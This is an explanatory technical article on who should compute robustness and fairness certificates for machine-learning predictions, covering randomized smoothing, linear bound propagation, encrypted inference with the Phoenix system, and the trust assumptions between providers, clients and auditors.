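# Who should run certification of machine learning predictions: the provider or the client

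## What a certificate for a prediction is and how one is computed

A certificate for a prediction is a mathematical guarantee about one answer from a machine learning model. It usually guarantees either that small changes to the input would not change the answer or that similar people would get the same answer. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated probability of error. Producing a certificate takes computation beyond the prediction itself. When a company offers its model as an online service, that computation could run on the company's machines, the customer's, or both. This choice determines whose care and honesty the guarantee depends on and what private information each side must reveal.

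*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes two services where a certificate matters. In one, an applicant sends financial records to a bank, and a model decides whether the applicant is eligible for a loan. A model that has learned from past decisions can copy their biases, and two applicants with only minor differences may receive opposite answers. A certificate would show that this applicant's answer does not depend on such a difference. If the procedure cannot produce a certificate, the bank passes the case to a member of staff.

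In the other service, a hospital or a patient sends a scan to an online diagnostic model. Measurement error alters every scan slightly, and some people have a motive to tamper with theirs, for instance to get compensation. The useful guarantee is that no small change, accidental or deliberate, would have altered the diagnosis.

### Provider, client and auditor

The provider, such as the bank or the company behind the diagnostic service, owns the model and holds its weights, the numbers set during training that determine every answer. The weights are valuable intellectual property, so the provider wants to keep them secret. It also wants to show that its answers are reliable. *Reliability Guarantees on Private Data* (Jovanović, 2022) points out that a fairness guarantee on a loan decision benefits both the provider and the client, since it raises trust and regulation may require it.

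The client (the applicant, patient or hospital) holds the input and wants a dependable answer, preferably without handing over financial or medical records in readable form.

An auditor, such as a regulator, typically has neither the weights nor the inputs and wants evidence that the provider's claims are true. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes one risk for auditors, model swapping, in which a dishonest provider uses different models for different customers and no one notices because the weights are confidential.

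Certification also needs parameters, such as the distance to certify, the amount of noise, the number of trials and the tolerated error. Methods that rely on chance need the random noise itself too. Neither the provider nor the client is the obvious party to set the parameters or draw the noise. In the system of Jovanović and colleagues, the provider sets the noise parameters and draws the noise. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method without noise and lets the client choose the distance and keep it hidden from the provider. Whoever draws the noise has to draw it afresh for every query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes an attacker who fully knows the model and the original input but does not know the noise when choosing how to alter that input.

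### Local robustness

Take a classifier F, which assigns each input to one of several classes, and an input x that it puts in class k. F is locally robust at x within radius R if

F(x + δ) = k for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The most common measure is the Euclidean one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel or attribute. Once a procedure has established the statement for some R, that R is the certified radius.

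The definition only compares the model's answers with one another, so a certified diagnosis can still be wrong if the model gives the same wrong answer for all the inputs being compared.

A certification procedure is sound if it certifies an answer only when that answer is stable everywhere within the radius, and complete if it refuses only when some change within the radius flips the answer. The certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues consider are sound but not complete, as are both methods described below. When such a procedure abstains, meaning that it returns no certified prediction, the client cannot conclude that the answer is fragile, because the answer may be stable and the procedure too weak to prove it.

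### Individual fairness as robustness under a weighted distance

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In its general form, it limits the difference between two people's outcomes to L times the difference between the people, for some constant L. For a classifier, the difference in outcome is 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they do not.

The difference between the people depends on a similarity constraint θ, a list with one number for each attribute. The entry θᵢ is the smallest gap in attribute i that makes two otherwise identical people dissimilar. Write δᵢ for the actual gap between two people in that attribute, divide it by θᵢ, square the result, and add up over all attributes. With L = 1 the rest takes three lines:

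1. Fairness requires (0 or 1) ≤ Σ (δᵢ/θᵢ)².
2. If the two people get different answers, the left side is 1, so Σ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≥ 1.
3. Turned round: whenever Σ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² < 1, the two people get the same answer.

The last line is local robustness with radius 1, under a distance that weights attribute i by 1/θᵢ² (a special case of the Mahalanobis distance). A procedure that certifies robustness under this distance therefore also certifies individual fairness.

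Jovanović and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They set θ to 2 for age and 1 for education level. Someone who differs from the applicant only by 1 in age is at distance 0.5 and must get the same answer. Someone one education level higher is at distance 1, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Choosing θ therefore means judging who counts as similar, and Jovanović and colleagues argue that a regulator should make that judgement.

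Yadav and colleagues also turn fairness into a robustness problem, but in a slightly different way. They give sensitive attributes such as race a weight of zero and all other attributes a weight of one, so two people who differ only in race count as identical. They then fix the sensitive attributes at one combination of values, measure how far the remaining attributes can move before the decision changes, and repeat this for every combination. The smallest of these distances is the certificate. If one sensitive attribute has three possible values and another has two, the provider must solve six robustness problems for each applicant.

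*fAux* (2022), a paper on testing individual fairness, finds that the criteria for robustness and individual fairness have nearly identical formulas but different purposes. Robustness testing looks for weakness against anomalous inputs, while fairness testing looks for dependence on protected attributes. The similar formulas are convenient when deciding who should run certification, because one algorithm can serve both the loan prediction and the scan prediction.

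### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by running the model on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary model, called the base classifier. Each noisy copy of an input x is made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The base classifier classifies each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common class.

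This vote is hard to overturn with a small change. Suppose class k wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies of x. The noisy copies of a slightly shifted input x + δ overlap heavily with those of x, so the share cannot fall very far. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case, whatever the base classifier is, it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Class k keeps its majority as long as this number exceeds one half, and that is the case whenever ‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

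The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift. Because such a classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Real networks seem more robust than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed image classifier and changed its answer within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.

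For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so the procedure has to estimate it from samples. The version that Jovanović and colleagues use fixes the target radius in advance:

1. Choose the noise level σ, a threshold τ, an error level α and two sample sizes, n₀ and n.
2. Make n₀ noisy copies of x, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class k as a guess.
3. Make n fresh noisy copies, run the base classifier on those, and count how often k wins.
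4. Apply a one-sided binomial test to the count. That is, suppose the true share p were only τ, and compute the probability that k would win at least as often as it did.
5. If this probability is at most α, return class k with the certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 needs fresh copies because the class that leads in the first batch may lead partly by luck, and counting the same batch again could overstate its lead. If step 2 picks a class other than the true favourite, that class will almost never pass the test, so the usual result is an abstention rather than a false guarantee.

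The original procedure of Cohen and colleagues differs in the last two steps. It computes a lower confidence bound on p from the count and returns the largest radius that this bound supports, so each input gets its own radius. In both versions, α limits the probability, over the random draws of noise, that the procedure issues a false certificate.

For fairness, only the shape of the noise changes. Jovanović and colleagues draw noise with a standard deviation proportional to θᵢ for attribute i, so the attributes in which people may differ a lot receive the most noise. This method needs a positive weight on every attribute, because zero weights, which Yadav and colleagues use, would require infinite noise.

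### A worked example with 128 noisy copies

For a model that recognises handwritten digits, Jovanović and colleagues used σ = 0.5, n₀ = 32, n = 128, α = 0.001 and a test threshold of 0.76. Of that threshold, 0.01 is a safety margin for noisy copies that their system, Phoenix, may misjudge because it works on encrypted inputs. The radius therefore comes from the remaining 0.75:

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.5 × 0.674 ≈ 0.34.

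Cohen and colleagues note that, for images, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by about 25 levels each. A distance of 0.34 would then allow one pixel to change by about 86 levels, or a hundred pixels by about 9 each. A person would hardly see the change to the hundred pixels.

To pass the test, class k must win so many of the 128 copies that the count would be very unlikely if its true share were exactly 0.76. With that share, it would win about 97 copies on average.

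| Wins out of 128 | Probability of at least this many if p = 0.76 | Result at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.0040 | abstain |
| 111 | 0.0019 | abstain |
| 112 | 0.00088 | certify |
| 113 | 0.00038 | certify |

The pass mark is 112, or 87.5% of the copies, well above the 76% in the threshold, because the error level is strict and the sample is small. This also makes the outcome for borderline inputs depend partly on chance. If the true share is 87.5%, the procedure certifies the same scan in a little over half of its runs and abstains in the others.

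A small sample also limits the radius. If all 128 copies get the same label, then with α = 0.001 one can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/128), or about 0.947, which supports a radius of at most about 0.81 at this noise level. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, even when every copy gets the same label. They used that many in their experiments, and certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds.

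Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 copies per input and still consider this too much computation for many deployments. Their alternative certifies with a single run of the model, after calibration on a set of sample inputs. In their ImageNet test at radius 0.14, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it only limits how often, on average over many inputs, the procedure approves an answer that an attacker has flipped. A bank could quote that figure for its applicants as a whole, but not as an assurance to any one of them.

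### Whose prediction the certificate covers

The certificate from randomized smoothing holds for the smoothed classifier. It implies nothing about what the base classifier answers on the original, noise-free input.

Suppose a bank's base classifier refuses an application as submitted but approves 120 of its 128 noisy copies. The procedure certifies "approve". If the bank sends out the base classifier's refusal with this certificate attached, the certificate covers a decision the applicant did not get. So whoever adds the noise must also supply the prediction that people act on. If the provider runs the procedure, it has to return the result of the vote. If the client runs it, by sending noisy copies to the service and counting the answers, the client has to act on the vote and disregard any single answer from the provider.

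Disagreement between the two classifiers is a practical concern with images. In an input with many coordinates, almost none of the noisy copies lie close to the original, and at moderate noise levels they look unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images, which only the provider can do. This training lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier that did best at radius 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certificate at that radius. The one that did best at radius 3.0 used four times as much noise. It classified 44% correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a certificate at radius 3.0.

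Predicting with the smoothed classifier takes much less computation than certifying the prediction. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues got an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's true answer, so the patient with the scan would not get a false diagnosis. But the attacker can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure keeps abstaining, and the patient may then get no diagnosis.

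### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation uses no noise, and its guarantee has no probability of error. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the main example, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN needs access to the network's internals.

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLU's bend at zero makes exact answers hard to compute. For ReLU networks, finding the exact distance to the nearest input that changes the answer is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which an exact solver needed several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

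CROWN computes a lower bound on that distance instead. For every neuron, it computes the range of values the neuron can take while the input stays within the chosen radius. Where the range includes zero, it replaces ReLU with two straight lines, one above the function over the whole range and one below it. Everything in the network is then linear, so the method can substitute backwards from the output to the input. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus a rival's score. The minimum of a linear function within a fixed radius has a simple formula. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no change within the radius can alter the prediction.

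A toy network shows both the method and its weakness. It has one input, x = 1, which may move by up to 0.5, and one neuron with the value z = 4x − 3. As x runs from 0.5 to 1.5, z runs from −1 to 3. Over that range, the line 0.75z + 0.75 stays at or above ReLU(z), and the line 0.75z stays at or below it.

Suppose the margin is 2 − 0.5 × ReLU(z). Replacing ReLU(z) with the upper line shows that the margin is at least 2.75 − 1.5x. This bound is never less than 0.5, so the prediction is certified.

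Suppose instead that the margin is 0.2 + ReLU(z). The true margin is always at least 0.2, but replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line gives a bound of 3x − 2.05. This bound drops to −0.55 at x = 0.5, so the method must abstain even though the prediction is stable.

Choosing better lines and splitting the problem further fixes many such cases. In 2018 CROWN could produce a certificate for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Its descendant α,β-CROWN, which also divides difficult cases into smaller ones and bounds each separately, took first place among thirteen tools in a July 2026 competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Judging by the scoring, the field expects a verifier to abstain rather than risk a wrong answer, since a correct result earned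 10 points, an abstention earned nothing, and an incorrect result lost 150. Ladner and colleagues also caution that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic. Computers round, so behaviour extremely close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

Each step of the calculation uses the weights (the 4 and the −3 in the toy network), and the ranges depend on the input. Someone therefore has to hold both, or the parties have to compute on both without revealing them. Smoothing, by contrast, needs only the base classifier's outputs for a set of queries, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that it works even on models available only through an online interface. A client can therefore use smoothing to certify predictions even when the provider keeps its weights private.

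Smoothing also works better on large models, but needs more computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues give it a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with 2,000 runs of the model per image. They quote 35% for a method that works from the weights and needs a single run, but that figure is for a different network, so the comparison is rough.

### Cryptographic tools

Cryptographic protocols can compute or check a certificate while keeping the weights, the input or both secret. What a protocol guarantees depends on how the parties might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to work out the other side's secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. The client needs only secrecy if the provider is semi-honest, because the provider will compute the certificate correctly. If the provider is malicious, the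 client also needs evidence that the computation was done correctly.

**Fully homomorphic encryption** lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. The client sends the provider an encrypted version of x. The provider applies a function to it and returns an encrypted answer, which only the client can decrypt. The US standards institute NIST's overview *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)* distinguishes schemes for exact work on bits, exact work on large integers and approximate work on fractional numbers. Machine learning mostly uses the approximate kind. In the scheme that Jovanović and colleagues chose, the basic operations are additions, multiplications and rotations of lists of numbers. The scheme has no basic operation for comparing two numbers, so even picking the class with the highest score takes a long chain of approximations. The encryption hides the input but does not show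 which function the provider applied.

**Secure multiparty computation** lets parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. According to NIST's *PEC tools*, each party learns no more than it can determine from its own input and output. Many protocols use secret sharing. To share the number 7 using remainders after division by 100, a party can draw 52 at random, keep it, and send 55 to the other party. Each number alone is random, but they add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7. Parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages each time they multiply two shared numbers. Song and colleagues use secure multiparty computation to run linear bound propagation between semi-honest parties. The provider contributes the weights, the client contributes the input and the radius, and only the client learns the final bound.

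**A zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Yadav and colleagues list three properties. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement (completeness). A malicious prover has only a negligible chance of convincing a verifier of a false one (soundness). A malicious verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). In the loan case, the bank is the prover, the applicant is the verifier, and the statement is that a given fairness certificate follows from weights only the bank can see. Such a proof is useful here because measuring fairness often requires full access to a model's parameters, as *FairZK* (2025) notes. The drawback is that more complex statements take more computation to prove.

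A **commitment** is a short cryptographic value that a provider publishes to lock in its model's weights. It is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the provider cannot later produce different weights that match the same value. A commitment guards against model swapping, but it doesn't show whether the model is fair or robust. In the scheme of Yadav and colleagues, the provider commits before it deploys the model, and each customer's proof refers to that same commitment.

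## The case for the provider running certification

Jovanović and colleagues designed Phoenix so that the provider carries out every step of randomized smoothing, and they argue that the provider must do so. A certificate depends on choosing parameters carefully and running the procedure properly. If clients did this work, some would do it wrongly, by accident or on purpose, and the provider could no longer vouch for the results.

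Jovanović and colleagues use fairness as their main example. Suppose a loan applicant runs the procedure and sets the similarity constraint for age to 0.1, where the regulator intended 2. Every calculation may be correct, but the certificate covers only comparisons with people of almost exactly the same age. The applicant could get a certified approval from a model that would refuse someone a year older, yet the bank has assured its regulator that similar people get the same answer. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that smoothing on the client's side would end up "nullifying the efforts of the service provider" to prove its compliance to auditors.

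The argument depends on the client's motives. Phoenix considers three adversaries. Two are semi-honest, one on the provider's machines and one on the network, and both try to learn the client's input. The third is active and imperceptibly corrupts the input on the client's side, representing both measurement error and deliberate tampering. When Jovanović and colleagues explain why the provider must run the procedure, they assume this third adversary can also choose the parameters. But a stranger who tampers with a patient's scan harms the patient, who would want to run the procedure properly to guard against it. A client who picks convenient parameters must have something to gain from a bad certificate. A loan applicant might, but a patient who wants a second opinion does not.

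Jovanović and colleagues also expect client-side smoothing to need more communication and to make later changes to the service harder.

### Why a class gives away less than scores

Their other argument is that running certification helps the provider protect its model from theft. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Most earlier systems for encrypted inference sent the client all the encrypted scores, and the client decrypted them and picked the highest. Scores reveal much more about the model's weights than the winning class alone does, so a client who collects enough of them may be able to copy the model.

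*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier et al., 2025) describes a simple attack on a single layer of weighted sums. An input of all zeros returns the layer's constant terms. An input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns the constant terms plus the weights for that position, so subtracting the first result from the second gives those weights. A bank that scored loans with one weighted sum over 20 attributes would reveal all its weights in 21 queries. It is harder to recover weights from the final scores of a deep network, but those scores are still precise numbers that depend on the weights, whereas an answer of "approve" or "refuse" carries at most one bit of information.

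Phoenix therefore picks the winning class on the provider's side, under encryption. Jovanović and colleagues cite research from 2016 to 2021 on this point, including a paper that found that turning the scores into probabilities before returning them gives no meaningful protection.

This is a good reason for the provider to pick the winning class, but not necessarily to do the smoothing, because the provider could return only a class for each noisy copy and let the client count them. For a handwritten digit, the client would receive 160 classes (32 for the initial guess and 128 for the count), whereas Phoenix returns a single result. Client-side smoothing therefore leaks more than Phoenix, but far less than returning 160 sets of scores would.

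Not all newer systems have followed the advice. Biswas and colleagues built one in which the client still receives the final scores. They treat model stealing through repeated queries as out of scope, and report that the other approaches they compare do the same.

### How Phoenix smooths an encrypted input

The client encrypts its input once and sends a single ciphertext, which holds a list of numbers. With the settings Jovanović and colleagues chose, the list has room for 65,536 numbers, enough for 32 copies of a digit image.

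The provider makes the copies by repeatedly rotating the list and adding it to itself. It then draws Gaussian noise, which needs no encryption, and adds it to the encrypted copies. The 32 copies for the initial guess fill one ciphertext, and the 128 copies for the count fill four more.

Next, the provider runs the network on all the copies. ReLU would need a comparison with zero, so the provider replaces it with the quadratic function c₂x² + c₁x and learns both coefficients when training the network.

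Picking the highest score also requires comparisons. Jovanović and colleagues build them from an approximation of the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The provider can approximate this function by applying a polynomial several times in a row. For example, applying (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly, starting from 0.3, gives 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996. Phoenix uses more complex polynomials of this kind, taken from earlier research on comparing encrypted numbers.

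With a sign function, the provider can run a tournament among the scores:

1. Subtract every score from every other, and take the sign of each difference.
2. Add up the signs, so that each class gets its wins minus its losses. With c classes, the highest score always ends up with c − 1.
3. Subtract c − 2 from each tally and divide by 2c − 2. Only the winner's tally is still positive.
4. Apply the sign function again, and convert the results to 1 for the winner and 0 for every other class.

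With four classes, the numbers could look like this:

| Raw score | Wins minus losses | After step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −5/6 | 0 |

Adding up these outputs over the 128 copies gives the number of votes for each class, still in encrypted form.

The tournament takes a lot of computation because a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, and raising that limit slows every operation. By Jovanović and colleagues' formula, the digit model needs 53 multiplications in a row, 45 of them to pick the winner. Copying ordinary smoothing exactly would take two tournaments to make the initial guess, one for the noisy copies and another for their vote totals. Phoenix instead averages the raw scores of the 32 copies and runs one tournament on the averages. As in ordinary smoothing, a wrong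 guess almost always leads to an abstention.

Smoothing ends with a binomial test, which uses a function that is hard to compute under encryption. But once the provider has fixed the number of copies, the threshold and the error level, only the vote count varies, and a higher count always makes the test easier to pass. The provider can therefore work out the pass mark in advance, which is 112 votes out of 128 for the digit model. The provider subtracts 111 from the count of every class and multiplies the result by the list that marks the guessed class, which sets all the other entries to zero. It then returns the product to the client as one ciphertext.

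### What the client decrypts

The client decrypts the list, rounds each entry to the nearest whole number and looks for the one that is not zero. A positive entry means the class in that position has a certificate. If the entry is negative, or every entry is zero, the procedure has abstained and the client should discard the prediction. The provider also sends the certified radius (or the similarity constraint, for fairness) and the error bound, neither of which needs encryption.

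Suppose the guessed class is the digit 7. If 7 wins 120 votes, the client finds a 9 in the position for that digit and has a certified answer. If 7 wins 105 votes, the client finds −6 and the result is an abstention, but the client can still see that 7 was the leading candidate and fell short by seven votes. The client learns nothing about the class only when the count is exactly 111.

So the client receives more than the bare class assumed in the argument about model stealing. The vote margin is a rough measure of the model's confidence, coarser and noisier than a raw score. Jovanović and colleagues point out that applying the sign function once more would hide both the margin and the uncertified class. They left this step out because it would have added more multiplications.

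### How often a certificate could be wrong

Ordinary smoothing has an error level α (0.001 here), and Phoenix adds a second source of error because its sign function is only approximate. Jovanović explains that a poor approximation could invalidate the guarantee, and that the provider cannot check the scores because they are encrypted.

The polynomial (3x − x³)/2 shows the two ways the approximation can fail. Five rounds starting from 0.01 reach only 0.08, so the result doesn't clearly show which of two nearly equal scores is larger. Starting from 3, which is outside the range from −1 to 1, the polynomial gives −9 and then 351, so the output is useless.

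Phoenix therefore requires every score to lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, so that the provider can scale the differences between scores to fit between −1 and 1. It also requires any two scores for the same noisy copy to differ by at least a fixed amount. For the digit model, the limits are −80 and 60, and the smallest permitted difference is 0.0056. If both conditions hold, the approximation causes no errors in the result.

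Nobody can prove that a network will always meet these conditions, so the provider estimates how often it breaks them. The provider runs the model on unencrypted test data, counts the inputs that break the range condition, and calculates an upper confidence limit β_R on the true rate. For example, if none of 10,000 test images broke this condition, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 0.0003. It also calculates a second limit, β_D, from the inputs for which at least 1% of the noisy copies have two scores that are too close. The margin of 0.01 in the test threshold covers inputs with fewer such copies.

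A false certificate then requires an unlucky draw of noise, a score outside the range, or too many close scores. The probability that at least one of these happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The total error probability is therefore at most

ξ = α + β_R + β_D.

The highest value of ξ among the models that Jovanović and colleagues tested was 0.012. The provider has a 5% chance of setting β_R too low and a 5% chance of setting β_D too low, so this bound holds with 90% confidence. A larger test set would allow higher confidence.

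The three terms also give different kinds of guarantee. α holds for each input separately, since the only randomness is in the noise. The two β terms are averages over inputs that resemble the test data, so a patient with an unusual scan cannot tell from them whether the approximation worked for that scan. They are even less informative about a scan that somebody has altered, because an attacker can choose inputs that are nothing like the test data. Jovanović and colleagues allow for attacks when they choose the range. They take 200 training examples with extreme scores, alter them to push the scores further, and leave a small margin beyond the most extreme values they see. But they measure the violation rates on ordinary test data, so the bound has weaker support for altered inputs, where a client would most want a certificate.

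### Accuracy and running time in 2022

Jovanović and colleagues tested Phoenix on three main models. One classifies images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), another classifies objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and the third is the income model trained on census data.

| Model | Accuracy | Inputs certified | Error bound ξ | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.8% | 86.1%, radius 0.34 | 0.0028 | 15 minutes |
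| Photographs | 52.7% | 47.7%, radius 0.17 | 0.0120 | about 110 minutes |
| Income | 81.6% | 95.7%, fairness | 0.0014 | 7 minutes |

The evaluation of Phoenix compared it with ordinary smoothing on the same noise to find out whether encryption changed the results. It was limited to about 100 encrypted runs per model. The inputs were chosen to give roughly equal numbers of abstentions, correct certified answers and wrong certified answers, because a random selection would have contained mostly easy cases. The complete test sets were also run through a simulation that reproduces all of Phoenix's approximations without encryption.

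The final outcome was the same in every encrypted run and in at least 99.97% of the simulated ones, and further simulations with more noise gave similar agreement. For about 5% of the photographs, the shortcut for the initial guess picked a different class from ordinary smoothing. This rarely changed the outcome, because when the leading class is that uncertain, the prediction usually fails the test anyway. Miscounting one copy out of 128 also seldom changes the result of the vote.

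The times come from a machine with 64 processor cores and leave out a one-time setup of up to 15 minutes per client. For the digit model, copying the input and adding noise took 37 seconds, running the network 662 seconds, picking the winning classes 157 seconds, and counting less than one second. Adding one layer to the network more than doubled the total, to 32 minutes.

These running times restricted Phoenix to very small networks. Its accuracy on photographs was low partly for this reason and partly because the networks were trained on noisy images. A provider that wanted to follow the argument of Jovanović and colleagues in 2022 could do so for a model that assesses loan applications with a few attributes, but hardly for one that analyzes medical scans.

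### Encrypted inference in 2025 and 2026

Encrypted inference has become much faster since then. Many of the recent papers use ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. It classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly in the encrypted systems that Biswas and colleagues tested.

Some of the gains come from hardware. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) describes a reprogrammable chip that handles the most common calculation in this type of encryption. In *NPUFHE*, Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the whole computation on a processor made for ordinary AI work. Other gains come from reorganising the work. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes a system that processes images in batches of 512. Biswas and colleagues have the client decrypt each layer's results, apply ReLU and encrypt them again. Their provider shuffles the intermediate results so that the client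 cannot recover the weights.

| Source | Set-up | ResNet-20, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Orion, an earlier system, on one processor thread | 866.5 |
| *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* | ordinary processor | 393.9 |
| *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* | the same, with the additional chip | 190.8 |
| Biswas and colleagues | graphics processor, with help from the client | 25.7 |
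| Changke and colleagues | one AI processor | 9.87 |
| *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* | average over a batch of 512 | 8.86 |

These times are for plain predictions, without smoothing or an encrypted tournament among the scores, so comparing them with Phoenix takes some arithmetic. Smoothing suits batch processing because the noisy copies of an input all share a key. A provider normally cannot batch encrypted inputs from different clients, since each client has its own key. At 8.86 seconds per image, a batch of 512 copies would take about 76 minutes. Phoenix needed 110 minutes for 72 copies on a much less accurate network. The tournament would add to the 76 minutes, and the provider would have to retrain ResNet-20 on noisy images.

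For small networks, a single encrypted prediction now takes about a second. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* reports 1.44 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.80 seconds with an added FPGA, for a three-layer digit network with quadratic functions that is slightly larger than the one in Phoenix. That network needed only five multiplications in a row, compared with 53 for the digit model in Phoenix, so a full smoothing run would take longer than these times suggest. In 2022 Jovanović and colleagues thought that special hardware could bring Phoenix below one second, but none of the newer papers reports such a run.

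Researchers have also made progress on the limit to multiplications. An operation called bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext so that the provider can continue multiplying. Jovanović and colleagues considered it largely impractical in 2022 and did not use it. Changke and colleagues report 0.95 seconds for one bootstrapping operation, and their ResNet-20 figure includes all the bootstrapping the network needs. A successor to Phoenix could therefore combine a deeper network with the tournament, but the system of Changke and colleagues would have to be tested on the tournament to show how much computation this would take.

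Certifying large encrypted images still takes far too long. Biswas and colleagues needed about three hours to process one ImageNet photograph with Orion on a single thread. At that speed, a smoothing run with the 2,000 copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues use would take 250 days. Biswas and colleagues' faster system takes just over six minutes per photograph on 32 threads, not counting network transfer, so the same run would still take almost nine days. For now, a provider can certify encrypted loan applications and small images, but a client with a full-size scan has to choose between encryption and a smoothing certificate.

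### What the client has to take on trust

In Phoenix, the client cannot check that the provider followed the protocol. The provider could run the network once, without noise, and return an encrypted 9 in the position for "approve". After decryption, this looks exactly like the result of an honest run with 120 votes. The client also cannot check the radius or the error bound, because both are numbers that the provider sends.

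A provider would have reasons to cut corners. Smoothing a single digit properly took 64 processor cores 15 minutes, and in the loan service every abstention sends a case to a member of staff. The provider could save money by using less noise, a lower pass mark or fewer copies, and no client would notice. But because encryption prevents it from reading an application, the provider cannot skip the procedure for people with a certain income or ethnic background unless it already knows who they are.

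*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defends the usual assumption that the provider is more trustworthy than the client. A service has one provider, which controls access to its machines and would face serious public consequences if someone caught it cheating. It has many clients, who use their own equipment and have varied motives, and a single dishonest client is enough to cause harm. This is a reasonable view of which side is more likely to cheat. But the threat of public consequences only works if somebody can discover the cheating, and in Phoenix neither the client nor an auditor can. Jovanović and colleagues argue that sloppy or dishonest execution by the client makes a certificate worthless, but the same reasoning applies to the provider. They avoid this problem by assuming a semi-honest provider.

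### What a dishonest client can still do

Xue and colleagues also show that dishonest clients are a real concern for encrypted inference. They studied systems that return raw scores, where a client can make small changes to an input, watch how the scores respond, and work towards an input that gets the answer it wants, such as access to a building protected by face recognition. On CIFAR-10, their attack produced a chosen wrong class for 94% of images, using an average of about 200 queries per image.

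In the defence proposed by Xue and colleagues, the provider adds a little random noise to the scores before returning them. Honest clients rarely notice, because the top score is usually well above the others, but an attacker can no longer reliably tell whether a small change to the input helped. When the model was also trained with noise, 91.9% of attacks aimed at a chosen class failed on CIFAR-10, as did 63.4% of attacks aimed at any wrong class. When attackers sent each query three times and averaged the answers, the failure rate for attacks aimed at a chosen class fell to 83.5%. The defence still assumes a semi-honest provider.

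This result supports the advice to keep scores away from clients. Phoenix never returns them, so an attacker would have only the vote margin, and the additional sign step would remove that too. The noise in Xue and colleagues' defence gives no guarantee, and its success rates apply only to the attacks they tried. Phoenix's certificate does give one, but for a small radius. The successful alterations in the CIFAR-10 attack had an average Euclidean size of 4.9, while Phoenix certified a radius of 0.17 on the same dataset. The two papers may scale pixel values differently, but the gap is large.

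Certification by the provider also does not restrict what a client submits. The provider cannot read the input, so it cannot distinguish a genuine payslip or face from an altered one, and the certificate applies to whichever the client sent. A client who gets an abstention can encrypt the same input again and resubmit it. The provider cannot tell that the two ciphertexts contain the same input, so it can only limit the number of queries.

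### Who relies on the certificate

The case for the provider is strongest when a bad certificate harms someone other than the client. If a loan applicant chooses the parameters for a fairness certificate, the choice affects other applicants, and the bank answers to its regulator for the consequences. Similarly, if a patient wants to use a diagnosis to claim compensation, the insurer has no reason to accept a certificate that the patient computed with parameters they chose themselves.

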